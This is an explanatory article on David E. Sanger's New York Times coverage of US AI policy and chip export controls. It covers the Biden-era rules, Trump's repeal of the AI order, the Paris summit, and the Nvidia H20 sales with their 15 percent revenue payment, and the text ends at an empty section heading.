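# David E. Sanger's reporting on Trump administration AI and chip export policy

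## Sanger's beat and the chip controls Trump inherited

David E. Sanger is an American journalist who covers the White House and national security for The New York Times. Since Donald Trump's second term began in January 2025, Sanger's beat has included a change in artificial intelligence (AI) policy. Trump repealed Joe Biden's main AI safety order, judged AI policy mainly by how it affected competition with China, and later let the American chip designer Nvidia sell China processors that export controls had blocked. Export controls forbid selling a technology abroad or require a government licence to do so. Biden left Trump several years of these controls, aimed mostly at keeping the best AI chips out of China, along with an executive order and a national security memorandum on how American companies and agencies should build and use AI.

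Sanger joined the Times in 1982, covered the early days of Silicon Valley as a business correspondent and then spent six years in Japan, according to *David Sanger*, a first-person profile published by The Conference Board. He was on the Times team that won a Pulitzer Prize in 1999 for articles on American companies selling sensitive technology to China with Washington's approval. For the book *New Cold Wars* (2024), Sanger and the researcher Mary K. Brooks interviewed the chairman of TSMC, the company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, in Taiwan. Brooks said in the Wilson Center's *China's Rise and Russia's Invasion* that they asked how long TSMC could keep producing for both China and the United States.

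Sanger writes both news reports and news analyses, and the difference affects how far readers can rely on a claim. A news report covers what happened and who said so. An analysis also includes the reporter's interpretation, and Sanger describes these pieces as ones that "explain the underlying factors that led to a major decision". In a May 2023 analysis of AI and weapons, Sanger (2023) wrote that Biden had presented the chip controls partly as help for American industry, while the Pentagon and the National Security Council had "a second agenda: arms control". The article doesn't attribute this to a named official, so readers have to rely on Sanger's knowledge of what officials were thinking. Labels don't reliably identify analyses. One reprint ran the piece under the heading "Analysis", but The Japan Times' *David E. Sanger*, the paper's list of Sanger's articles, shows it without the tag.

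### Why AI depends on advanced chips

Developers train a language model by repeatedly adjusting billions of numerical weights, and each adjustment takes an enormous number of multiplications. Chips descended from graphics processors do many of these multiplications at once. People in the field call this processing capacity compute. The journalist Alex W. Palmer wrote that OpenAI reportedly used 10,000 of the most advanced chips then available to train ChatGPT.

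Compute is also the United States' clearest advantage over China. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden administration, made that case at a December 2025 Council on Foreign Relations briefing, *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race*. McGuire judged the two countries level, or China ahead, on data, talent, algorithms and electricity. China is well behind in chips because TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML that China cannot yet copy.

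The importance of the best individual chip is disputed. An article in Fortune (2025) argues that performance depends heavily on how engineers package and connect chips, which China does very well, and that Huawei's newest clusters outperform any Nvidia system without using the most advanced chips. Older chips use more electricity for the same work, but China is adding power supply much faster than the United States. If the article is right, chip controls make Chinese AI more expensive and slower to deploy but don't limit how capable it can become.

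### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

Trump's first administration tried this kind of pressure before Biden did. In 2019 it put Huawei on a blacklist that barred the company from getting American technology without a licence, but suppliers got around the ban by shipping from outside the United States. The administration responded in 2020 with the foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to goods made anywhere with American tools or know-how. The Wire China, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, traced how a group of think-tank analysts saw the rule's potential, joined the Biden administration in 2021 and applied it to AI chips.

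In August 2022 officials privately told Nvidia that it now needed licences to sell China its two flagship AI chips, the A100 and the H100. On 7 October the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes export controls and grants licences, issued a public rule with a presumption that BIS would refuse such licences. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had given the reasoning three weeks earlier, saying that staying a couple of generations ahead of China was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

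Military worries drove much of this. China was using supercomputing and AI to develop stealth and hypersonic weapons and to attack the US government's most encrypted messages, according to intelligence reports described in a New York Times article that the NZ Herald reprinted. Sanger's "arms control" reading fits that account. According to him, officials also hoped that slowing the Chinese military would give governments time to agree on rules for AI in weapons.

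The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it reached both a processing score of 4,800 and a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for moving data to other chips. Worldcrunch pointed out that these figures came from Nvidia's A100. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same processing power but a transfer speed of 400 gigabytes per second, and sold it legally to China. The H800 was a similar substitute for the H100.

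*Where the Chips Fall*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds two mistakes in the design of the 2022 controls. BIS put too much weight on transfer speed, which manufacturers could understate or leave adjustable after the sale. It also underestimated how far a developer could get by connecting large numbers of weaker chips, which is inefficient but works.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the transfer-speed test, which put the A800 and H800 off limits, and extended the rule to the overseas facilities of companies headquartered in China. The Wire China reported that the Commerce Department had wanted to let Nvidia keep selling something "basically equivalent" to the A800, but that the White House and three other agencies overruled it. Nvidia's revenue from China still almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, though China's share of the company's total revenue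 fell from 21 to 13 percent because sales elsewhere grew faster.

### Working out a chip's score

The remaining score, total processing performance, is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. A chip can typically do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, so the product is the same for both, which stops companies from gaming the score through their choice of bit length. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China.

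Two Nvidia chips matter most for what Trump did later. The H20 is a chip that Nvidia designed for China to stay under the limits. The H200 is a much faster one, the best of the generation before Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The usual figures for 16-bit arithmetic are about 148 trillion operations per second for the H20 and 989 trillion for the H200, so:

- H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368
- H200: 989 × 16 = 15,824

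| Chip | Total processing performance | Compared with 4,800 | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 1.04 times | about 2.0 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 0.49 times | about 4.0 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 3.3 times | about 4.8 |

The A100 scores just above the threshold, as one would expect if officials set the threshold to cover it. The 2023 rule added a measure of performance per unit of chip area, so that companies could not split a powerful processor into small pieces. For chips above a modest density, it also set a second, lower threshold of 2,400. The H20 scores 32 points below that, which looks equally deliberate.

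By this measure, the H200 is 6.7 times as powerful as the H20, which is consistent with McGuire's remark that the H200 was six times better than the best chip then available to China. McGuire also put the H200 at nine times the export-control limit, but it is 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold.

The last column of the table gives memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from its own memory, which the score leaves out. Bandwidth matters most when a finished model is answering questions, because the chip has to read essentially all of the model's weights to produce each word or fragment of a word. A model with 70 billion weights stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 reading 4,000 gigabytes per second can read those weights about 57 times a second, and an H200 about 69 times. For a single user, the H20 therefore reaches more than 80 percent of the H200's speed with 15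 percent of its processing score. The gap widens when a company serves many users at once, because they share each read and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck again. Training relies much more heavily on arithmetic, so the H20 is a poor chip for training but a good one for running models. The dispute over the H20 in 2025 was partly about this second use, which the 4,800 threshold does little to measure.

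### How much time the controls bought

Sanger has approved of the chip controls since they appeared, but has always doubted that they would hold. A month after the October 2022 rule, he told Ian Bremmer on GZERO World (2022) that the surprise was how long Washington had taken to act. He also compared the policy to fingers in a dyke. It might delay China by years, but "sooner or later China is going to figure this out", and the delay would only be useful if the United States built its own chip factories in the meantime. He estimated that the plants then under construction in the American Southwest would address less than 5 percent of the problem.

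ChatGPT came out a few weeks after that interview. In May 2023 Sanger wrote that alarm over such software had made the chip limits look like "just a temporary fix". In the same article, some experts countered that nobody could stop the software from spreading, so specialised chips were the best thing left to restrict.

*New Cold Wars* came out in April 2024, and Sanger discussed it that spring on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *America's New Cold Wars, With David Sanger*. He said the book was more complimentary about the chip restrictions than about anything else Biden had done to contain China. As evidence that they worked, he pointed out that the Chinese leader Xi Jinping had spent about an hour complaining about them to Biden at their meeting in California in November 2023. Sanger conceded that the controls would push China to develop its own chips faster, but said "it's the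 only thing we've got to build a little time". He also thought the administration had gained less time than it believed.

Xi's complaint is decent evidence that the controls hurt, but it doesn't show how long the delay will last, which is what Sanger doubted. Sanger also described the rules too narrowly. He said on the podcast that they covered chips with circuitry of three nanometres and below, but BIS set its chip test by performance, and the rules covered the A100, a seven-nanometre chip.

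Sanger cares about the length of the delay chiefly because of Taiwan. As long as China needs TSMC, it has a strong reason not to invade the island and wreck the factories, and Sanger expects that reason to weaken as Chinese companies catch up. But a rule that bars China from TSMC's best chips also weakens that reason, because China has less to lose if the factories stop. Sanger came close to this point in 2022, when he wondered aloud whether containment might push Beijing towards military moves, but he did not settle the question.

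Meanwhile, C4ADS, a research group that worked with the Times on an investigation published in August 2024, identified 12 state-affiliated entities in China that were buying restricted Nvidia chips. That finding is hard to reconcile with the statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that there is "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

### The AI diffusion rule

Officials also worried that China was obtaining chips through third countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In January 2025, in Biden's last days in office, BIS issued the AI diffusion rule, which extended chip licensing to most of the world. It sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy more or less freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained shut out. Every other country got a quota of 790 million points of total processing performance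 through 2027, enough for about 50,000 H200s at 15,824 points each. Small orders did not count towards the quota, and companies that met security standards could apply for larger allocations. The rule also introduced the first export restrictions on the weights of the most advanced closed models.

Nvidia vice president Ned Finkle immediately attacked the rule as a "regulatory morass" of more than 200 pages that officials had drafted in secret. Lobbying aside, export controls involved a real trade-off. Having more American chips abroad makes it more likely that some will reach China, but every sale Washington blocks leaves a customer whom Huawei might one day supply. Trump withdrew the rule before companies had to comply with it.

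### Biden's AI order and the 2024 memorandum

The controls dealt with what China could buy. For AI at home, Biden relied mainly on an executive order of 30 October 2023. That day, Sanger and Cecilia Kang, who covers technology policy for the Times, reported in *Biden to Issue First Regulations on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023) that developers of the most advanced systems would have to test whether their products could help make biological or nuclear weapons, and tell the government the results. Companies that run cloud services would have to report their foreign customers. Sanger and Kang tied this requirement to the chip controls. A Chinese developer who cannot buy an H100 can try to rent one through a cloud service. The order only recommended watermarks on AI-generated images and audio.

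Much of their article covers the order's limits. The order bound only American companies, it mostly did not apply to existing chatbots, and some of its directives were unenforceable. Biden could ask the Federal Trade Commission, an independent agency, to police the industry but could not order it to write rules. The Commerce Department had the firmest deadline, with 90 days to require reports from developers of powerful general-purpose models, according to a table of the order's provisions by the law firm Brownstein.

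Sanger and Kang also reported that the central national security rules would come in a separate memorandum by the following summer, and that much of it would probably stay classified. Biden signed the memorandum on 24 October 2024, a few months late. It is nearly 40 pages long, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, and has a classified annex on countering adversaries' use of AI.

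The memorandum told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI quickly. Introducing it, Sullivan said that they had to be "faster in deploying AI" than America's rivals, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*. But the memorandum also barred agencies from letting an AI system decide an asylum claim, or label someone a known terrorist without a human weighing the case. It treated private AI research and the chips behind it as national assets, which intelligence agencies were to help protect from foreign spies. Most of its deadlines fell after Biden left office, so the next president would decide whether agencies met them.

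## From AI safety rules to a race with China, January to July 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. Developers of the most powerful models no longer had to report their safety tests to the government. Biden had based that requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets presidents direct private industry, and the law stayed in force. AEI, a conservative think tank, suggested that Trump might find the power worth keeping. The revocation didn't affect the chip controls, which rest on separate export legislation, so the AI diffusion rule remained in place until May.

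A replacement order followed on 23 January. The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration presses AI agenda at odds with Europe's* quoted its key commitment, to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and drop whatever conflicted with the new goal. It also gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write an action plan. The review covered the October 2024 national security memorandum as well, because Biden's order had commissioned it.

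So for six months companies knew the goal but not the rules. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the House task force on AI, said that companies needed "clarity as soon as possible", according to the law firm Mintz (2025). The future of the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that tested models, was unclear until the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Britain had already replaced "safety" with "security" in the name of its own institute, but *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, finds that the institute's basic aims stayed the same. A new name alone is therefore weak evidence of a new policy, and the end of compulsory reporting in the United States is much stronger evidence.

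### DeepSeek and Stargate

On the day of Trump's inauguration, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's o1. A week later, DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* describes how the release made people reconsider where the two countries stood in AI.

David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, wrote on X that R1 proved Trump right to cancel Biden's order, which in his view had hobbled American companies without regard for whether China would do the same to its own. This argument is weak because the order mostly called for reports, and American labs were still ahead after more than a year under it.

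R1 had more to do with chips. DeepSeek trained R1's base model on about 2,000 H800 chips, which BIS did not ban until October 2023. This could mean that the controls failed, since a Chinese lab nearly caught up using weaker hardware, or that BIS banned the H800 too late. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, took the second view and called for stronger controls.

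On 21 January Trump appeared with technology executives to announce Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in American data centres over four years. He cited competition with China and spoke of an "emergency". The $500 billion was the companies' own projection, and the announcement changed no law.

### The Times report from Paris

Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy to foreign leaders at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February. The New York Times covered the speech in *Vance, in First Foreign Speech, Tells Europe That U.S. Will Dominate A.I.*

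Sanger may well have written that article, but a reprint in circulation has no byline. He was in Paris as the pool reporter, covering Vance on behalf of the whole press corps. Sanger (2025), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of February 11, 2025*, made several of the article's points, including that Vance didn't talk about "guardrails" and warned China without naming it. But every reporter on the pool list received those reports, and the Times had other people at the summit, so the overlap doesn't show who wrote the article.

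According to the Times, Vance told Europeans that they would have to choose between American technology and technology from authoritarian competitors who would use it against them. He promised that the most powerful systems would be built in the United States with American chips, and said that Washington did not want to "go it alone". To be partners, Europe would have to take apart much of its digital regulation, including much of its policing of disinformation. Vance did accept some rules, distinguishing between stopping a predator from reaching a child online and stopping adults from reading opinions that a government considers false.

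The article compares the speech with the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries, including the United States, warned of possible "serious, even catastrophic harm" from the most capable models and promised to work together. Vance opened by saying he had not come to talk about AI safety, and added that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He did not mention guardrails or equitable access, terms that leaders were used to hearing.

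The quotations are accurate but selective. The Washington Times (2025) printed the next sentence, in which Vance said that the future would be won "by building", from power plants to chip factories. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), an approving opinion piece, quotes a caveat that the Times left out, in which Vance said he did not mean that all safety concerns "go out the window". He didn't say which ones should stay, so the caveat doesn't overturn the article's account, but it does make the speech less dismissive than the Times made it sound.

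Some of the article is the writer's interpretation, with no official as its source. The writer calls the speech "clearly intended as a warning shot", says that Vance envisions Europe as a junior partner, and treats his tone as a sign of how Trump's national security team would deal with Europe that week. The word "dominate" in the headline is also partly interpretation, since the article doesn't quote Vance using it. The word is fair, though, because Trump's January order uses "dominance" and Sanger's pool notes describe the speech in the same way. Other outlets also saw the speech as a break with the past. CyberScoop's *In Paris, U.S. signals shift from AI safety to deregulation* (2025) describes the change in its title, and *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) called the speech a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks.

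The article is thinnest on the summit's communiqué, reporting in one sentence that Vance left without hearing the Europeans and that the United States and Britain then declined to sign. Britain said that the text did not go far enough on global governance and national security. Vance did not share that complaint, though a reader could easily assume from the article that the two governments had the same objection. Fifty-eight countries signed, including France, India and China. Vance had offered a choice between America and the authoritarians, but most of the European Union signed a statement on safe and trustworthy AI alongside Beijing.

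Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke right after Vance. She agreed that Europe had to cut red tape, but defended a more cooperative and open-source European approach and rejected the idea that Europe had already lost, because "the A.I. race is far from being over". She and Emmanuel Macron, the French president and co-host, both accepted that there was a race, though she disagreed with Vance about how to run it and who was in it. Vance was blunter than his hosts, but they were already moving in his direction. Macron had urged Europe to put innovation ahead of regulation and announced more than $100 billion in private investment, and the organisers had moved the summit's emphasis from catastrophic risk towards investment and practical uses. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Kevin Roose, a Times columnist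 who was there, was most surprised that policymakers had so little grasp of how soon powerful systems might arrive.

Vance met von der Leyen that afternoon at the American ambassador's residence, according to Sanger's pool notes. She praised the optimism in his speech with "no reference to the gaping divide on strategy". Sanger thought her "clearly restrained, at least in public", considering her angry statement earlier in the day about Trump's new 25 percent tariffs on steel. The trade dispute was only hours old, so she had good reason to avoid a second fight, and her mildness is weak evidence of what she thought of Vance's views on AI.

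### The end of the diffusion rule and the Gulf deals

On 13 May BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI diffusion rule, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect. It promised a formal repeal and a replacement later. It said the rule would have burdened American companies and insulted dozens of friendly countries by placing them in a second tier.

The withdrawal loosened the rules for third countries, but the same day BIS issued guidance meant to tighten them around China. The agency warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate American export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. It also cautioned against letting Chinese developers train models on American chips.

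Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day. Nvidia agreed to supply 18,000 of its Blackwell chips to Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, and on 15 May the American and Emirati governments announced a large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. A preliminary agreement would reportedly let the Emirates import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Biden's standard quota had been about 50,000 H200s through 2027. Exports to both countries still needed licences under older rules, so Washington kept its leverage, but it would now negotiate each sale instead of applying a published formula.

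Sanger had described this approach the evening before, on 12 May, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation with David E. Sanger* (2025). He told local journalists that the Times had published a piece that morning on how Trump had built the Gulf trip around deals "rather than around a vision of foreign policy". He said that encouraging democracy and joining alliances were not under consideration. Sanger was speaking about the trip in general and did not discuss chip exports.

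Sanger said much more about making chips at home. By his figures, an aircraft carrier costs about $15 billion and an advanced chip factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion. He argued that the factories were probably the more important purchase, but thought Congress would fund ten carriers and almost certainly not ten factories. Trump opposed the subsidies that Biden's CHIPS Act had created for such plants, and his administration was cutting basic research. "We're wasting a lot of time", Sanger said, while China had a directed investment programme. He had made much the same point in 2022 about using the time gained through export controls. Sanger considers the competition with China real, and in May 2025 he complained that Washington was competing badly.

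### The AI Action Plan

The plan Trump ordered in January came out on 23 July, one day after its 180-day deadline, under the title *Winning the Race*. It recommends more than 90 actions in three groups: speeding up innovation, building infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. Most are instructions to agencies to study, revise or propose something, and the plan by itself does not bind any company.

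Three executive orders that Trump signed the same day had more immediate force. One speeds up permits for data centres. Another promotes the export of complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications. The third requires agencies to buy only language models that meet the administration's standard of ideological neutrality. The plan also called for agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary funding, which would put pressure on states to regulate less without a new law from Congress.

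The plan still addresses safety. It recommends research into how models work and how to control them. It also calls for the renamed institute to test leading systems for national security risks, and for tighter screening of customers who order synthetic DNA. But the testing depends largely on companies' cooperation because the plan did not bring back Biden's reporting requirement.

### Is it a race?

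Sacks signed the plan's introduction with Secretary of State Marco Rubio and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios. They argue that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits, and they compare the contest to the space race. By their reasoning, a safety rule that slows American companies harms national security because it helps China catch up. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, presents Europe as a warning, arguing that layers of regulation discouraged investment there and that a weak Europe leaves authoritarian states with more influence over technology and speech.

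The framing of AI as a race with China predates Trump's return. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a columnist's recollection that private conversations with Biden's top officials about AI always came back to China, whatever those officials said in public about ethics or jobs. Sullivan's wish for the largest possible lead reflects the same thinking. Biden's team held this view and still imposed reporting duties on developers, so wanting to stay ahead does not by itself require dropping those duties.

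Some critics deny that the race exists in the form Washington describes. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* calls the story of a contest for global dominance largely "a fiction", promoted almost entirely by Westerners, many of whom profit from it. It says the real race is mostly between American companies. The point about self-interest has some support. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Amazon's submission on the action plan, which argued that policies favouring "technological dynamism and open markets" best serve national security. But a company can profit from an argument that is true, and the same paper finds that real security concerns are central to the framing. As late as November 2026, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that the two leaders still disagreed. But a government that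 is behind in chips has its own reasons to favour cooperation, and we can't know from Xi's speeches what China would do with a lead.

The safety objection is stronger because it applies even if the race is real. A model that helps someone build a biological weapon is dangerous whichever country made it, and if each government drops its safeguards for fear of the other, both end up more exposed. The title *Mutually Assured Deregulation* compares this situation to nuclear deterrence. The administration can answer that a Chinese lead would be worse than a somewhat riskier American one. For that answer to be convincing, it would have to show that testing and reporting slow American labs meaningfully, and neither Sacks's post about R1 nor the plan's introduction does so.

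Describing AI as a race also doesn't settle whether to sell chips to China. Washington should withhold them if computing power decides the race, but let Nvidia sell them if market share does. The plan favors exports to friendly countries to gain market share and restrictions on rivals to limit their computing power. Under the plan, the Commerce Department would explore location checks on advanced chips, work with intelligence agencies to catch smugglers, and add controls on components for chipmaking machines. Allies that refuse to match American controls could face tariffs or the foreign direct product rule. These measures concern enforcement, and the plan doesn't specify how powerful a chip China may buy. Earlier that month, Nvidia had announced that Washington would let it sell the H20 in China again.

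## The H20 sales and the 15 percent payment, April to November 2025

The July permission was the Trump administration's third change of course on the H20 in little more than three months. In early April officials had new controls on the chip ready to issue. The White House put them on hold after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. Feng and Allyn (2025) reported this for NPR in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*, citing two people who knew the plan. One of them said that Nvidia had promised to invest in American AI data centres. It was unclear whether Huang spoke to Trump that evening. Belanger (2025), in *Trump caving on Nvidia H20 export curbs*, cites NPR as saying that Huang paid for his seat, but NPR did not say this. A third source attributed the delays to a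 staff shortage at BIS after senior officials left in February.

Chinese technology companies, expecting a ban, bought $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of the year. Later in April the administration required licences for the H20 and for the MI308, a similar chip from Nvidia's smaller rival AMD, and apparently did not mean to grant any. China had supplied 24 percent of AMD's revenue in 2024, according to *Market opens for Nvidia and AMD GPUs following a White House meeting*. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge and expected to lose another $8 billion in sales, according to the Associated Press' *How Nvidia's chips became central to the U.S.-China trade war* (2025).

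Huang's lobbying and a trade truce with China both preceded the July reversal, and the public evidence doesn't show which mattered more. Huang lobbied for months, including in the Oval Office. He told Trump that the H20 was inferior to Nvidia's best processors and that bans helped Chinese competitors. Meanwhile, American and Chinese negotiators agreed that Washington would lower tariffs and ease export controls in return for Chinese rare-earth magnets, which are used in phones, electric cars and advanced weapons. Dominic Chiu, an analyst at Eurasia Group, told Advisor Perspectives (2025) that Trump was "not ideologically fixated on the need to have controls everywhere" and would trade controls for concessions.

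The Commerce Department did not begin issuing the licences until Friday 8 August, after Huang had met Trump again earlier that month. By Sunday the Financial Times, The New York Times and others were reporting that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the chips they sold in China. Trump confirmed the revenue share on Monday and said he had asked for 20 percent before Huang talked him down. NPR's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15%* (2025) noted that he did not mention AMD. Nvidia said only that it follows the government's rules. DW put the two companies' projected sales in China at more than $25 billion, which would bring the government about $3.75 billion.

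Beijing then discouraged purchases of the H20. Its cyberspace regulator asked Nvidia whether the chip contained a "backdoor", a hidden means of access or control, and an account linked to state television told buyers to avoid it. Nvidia denied building in any backdoor or kill switch, according to Straight Arrow News' *Trump administration secures 15% cut of Nvidia, AMD China chip sales*. Reports differ on how strongly Chinese officials warned companies. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Despite expectations, Trump did not discuss Nvidia's Blackwell chip with Xi* (2025), regulators cautioned firms over purchases, while Capital Brief's *Nvidia beats earnings, launches US$60b buyback but shares fall* (2025) reports that Beijing urged them not to use the H20. Neither describes a formal ban, but the effect was much the same. Nvidia stopped making H20s for China in August, a halt covered in CSIS's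 *U.S. Takes 10% Stake in Intel and Nvidia Halts H20 Production*, and in October Huang said that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero.

### Sanger and the H20

Searches turn up no article with Sanger's byline on any of these decisions, and no interview or panel in which he discussed them. Such an article may still exist, because Times articles often circulate without bylines. OODA Loop's *U.S. Government to Take Cut of Nvidia and AMD A.I. Chip Sales* reproduces the opening of the Times's 10 August report, which relies on three anonymous sources, but gives no byline. In the week of the July reversal, Sanger moderated a session on cyber intelligence at the Aspen Security Forum, according to the forum's *2025 Agenda* (2025). There is therefore no basis for crediting him with the paper's H20 coverage or with any of the objections to the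 sales.

His closest comment on the subject came on 12 May, about a month after the ban, at the Council on Foreign Relations event where he described Trump's Gulf trip. He granted that Trump's opening demand on tariffs had got China's attention, but asked "but at what cost?" He listed China's growing nuclear arsenal, the South China Sea and Taiwan among America's problems with China, and wondered, "do you distort the entire discussion by making it all about tariffs". He called this a mystery that he was still working out how to write about. He did not mention the H20, but his question soon applied to export controls too, because the truce made them part of the negotiations alongside tariffs.

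### Could the H20 serve China's military?

On 28 July, 20 people with backgrounds in national security policy wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, urging the administration to block the H20 again. They argued that the chip was strong at inference (running a finished model), that inference was behind much of the recent progress in AI, and that China's armed forces would benefit. The technical part of their argument is sound, because the H20's fast memory largely makes up for its low score when the chip is used for inference. Feng and Allyn had also reported that Chinese companies wanted the H20 for inference, and that DeepSeek was among its users.

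Trump called the H20 obsolete. Sacks called it a "deprecated chip" on CNBC, according to Lowe's *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (2025). Both were comparing it with Nvidia's other products, but the objection depends on how it compares with the chips China could get without Nvidia. Peter Harrell, a former Biden White House official, accepted in KUNC's *A look at the deal to allow Nvidia chip sales to China* (2025) that the chips were two or three years out of date, but said they were "still more advanced than anything China can make indigenously". Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, was more careful and told NPR that the H20 was better than "many, perhaps most" Chinese chips, though even on that estimate it could add a good deal to what China has.

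Huang addressed military use more directly, telling CNN in July that China's armed forces would not build on American technology because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. That may be true of weapons that have to work in a war. It is less convincing for research, planning and intelligence analysis, where losing the supply would be a nuisance but the chips already in place would keep running. C4ADS found that state-affiliated entities in China had already been buying banned Nvidia chips. These entities are not necessarily part of the army, so this doesn't prove military use of the H20, but it does suggest that fear of a cut-off deters fewer buyers than Huang implied.

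If Biden's officials saw the chip rules partly as arms control, as Sanger wrote in 2023, the H20's low score is little help in judging whether selling it is safe.

### Security for sale

Liza Tobin, who was China director on the National Security Council under Trump and then Biden, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the government was putting security restrictions "up for sale". Companies had not been able to pay to avoid such controls before, however much they stood to earn, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Trump's unusual Nvidia deal raises new corporate and national security risks*. Members of both parties in Congress objected. Moolenaar warned against a precedent that rewards the government for granting licences. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on Moolenaar's House committee on China, said that putting a price on security concerns signalled to China and America's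 allies that the country's principles were negotiable. Jake Sullivan, who had overseen Biden's controls, said in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that the controls should not be negotiable at all.

Moolenaar's point about incentives is the most useful of these because it leads to a prediction. A licensing office is supposed to judge whether a sale is dangerous. If the Treasury gets a cut, every refusal costs the government money, and refusing the most dangerous chips costs the most because they have the highest prices. On the day he confirmed the 15 percent, Trump said he was also open to letting Nvidia sell China a weakened version of its Blackwell chip. He compared this to selling other countries fighter jets with 20 percent less capability, according to Capital Brief's *Trump opens door to selling downgraded Nvidia Blackwell chip to China*. In December he approved the more powerful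 H200 and asked for 25 percent. Neither step proves that money drove the decision, but both are consistent with what Moolenaar feared.

Trump replied that he was giving Nvidia something valuable and the country should get something in return. "I want you to pay us as a country something", he recalled telling Huang. He and his allies thought it reasonable for the government to share in American companies' success abroad. This explains why a president might want the money, but it doesn't answer the security objection. Nvidia's payment does not make the H20 any less dangerous in Chinese hands, and if the chip is harmless, there was no security reason to restrict it. Harrell said the charge did nothing to reduce the risk, and suggested that limiting sales to even older chips might. An unnamed official told Reuters that selling the H20 did not compromise national security. If that is right, the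 licence was justified, but the administration still needs to explain why it banned the chip in April.

Trading export controls for rare earths is easier to defend than trading them for revenue, though critics often treat the two as the same. The military needs rare earth magnets for missiles and aircraft, so a president could reasonably give up some control over chips to secure them. *In China Truce on Tariffs and Rare Earths*, a report on the autumn trade truce reposted by the website Visit in Rajasthan, cites some analysts who thought Trump may have had little choice. The drawback is that Beijing learns it can use rare earths to bargain for looser controls. Christopher Padilla, a former export control official, said in the same report that the controls had become "a tradable item" and that Washington had discarded decades of precedent. Brett Fetterly, a former adviser to a Republican senator,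 said China had long wanted to tie security controls to trade talks and had now succeeded.

### Is the payment lawful?

The Constitution forbids taxes and duties on exports. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, on which BIS bases its controls, also bars the government from charging a fee for considering a licence application. Harrell and Padilla warned that the 15 percent payment had no precedent and might amount to an unconstitutional export tax.

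It is harder to argue that Nvidia and AMD paid voluntarily, and so were not taxed, because they could not sell the chips without licences. People familiar with the agreement said the payments were tied to getting those licences, and Trump himself described the money as the price of a "release". The payment could also be defended as a fee for a government service, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1998, in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* It struck down a harbour charge on exporters because the amount depended on the value of the cargo and not on how much they used the harbour. A share of revenue also rises with the value of the goods, and has no connection to what it costs BIS to process a licence. However, that case concerned a tax that Congress had passed, so it doesn't settle what happens when a company makes a bargain with the president.

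The administration's usual replies, that the H20 is obsolete or that it keeps China dependent, don't address whether the government may take a cut. The day after Trump's announcement, the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and the mechanics. Late in August, Nvidia told investors that officials had "expressed an expectation" of 15 percent but had published no regulation requiring it, and that any such request could expose the company to lawsuits. Nvidia had the clearest grounds for a challenge but little reason to bring one, because winning might have meant losing the licences.

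### Would sales keep China dependent?

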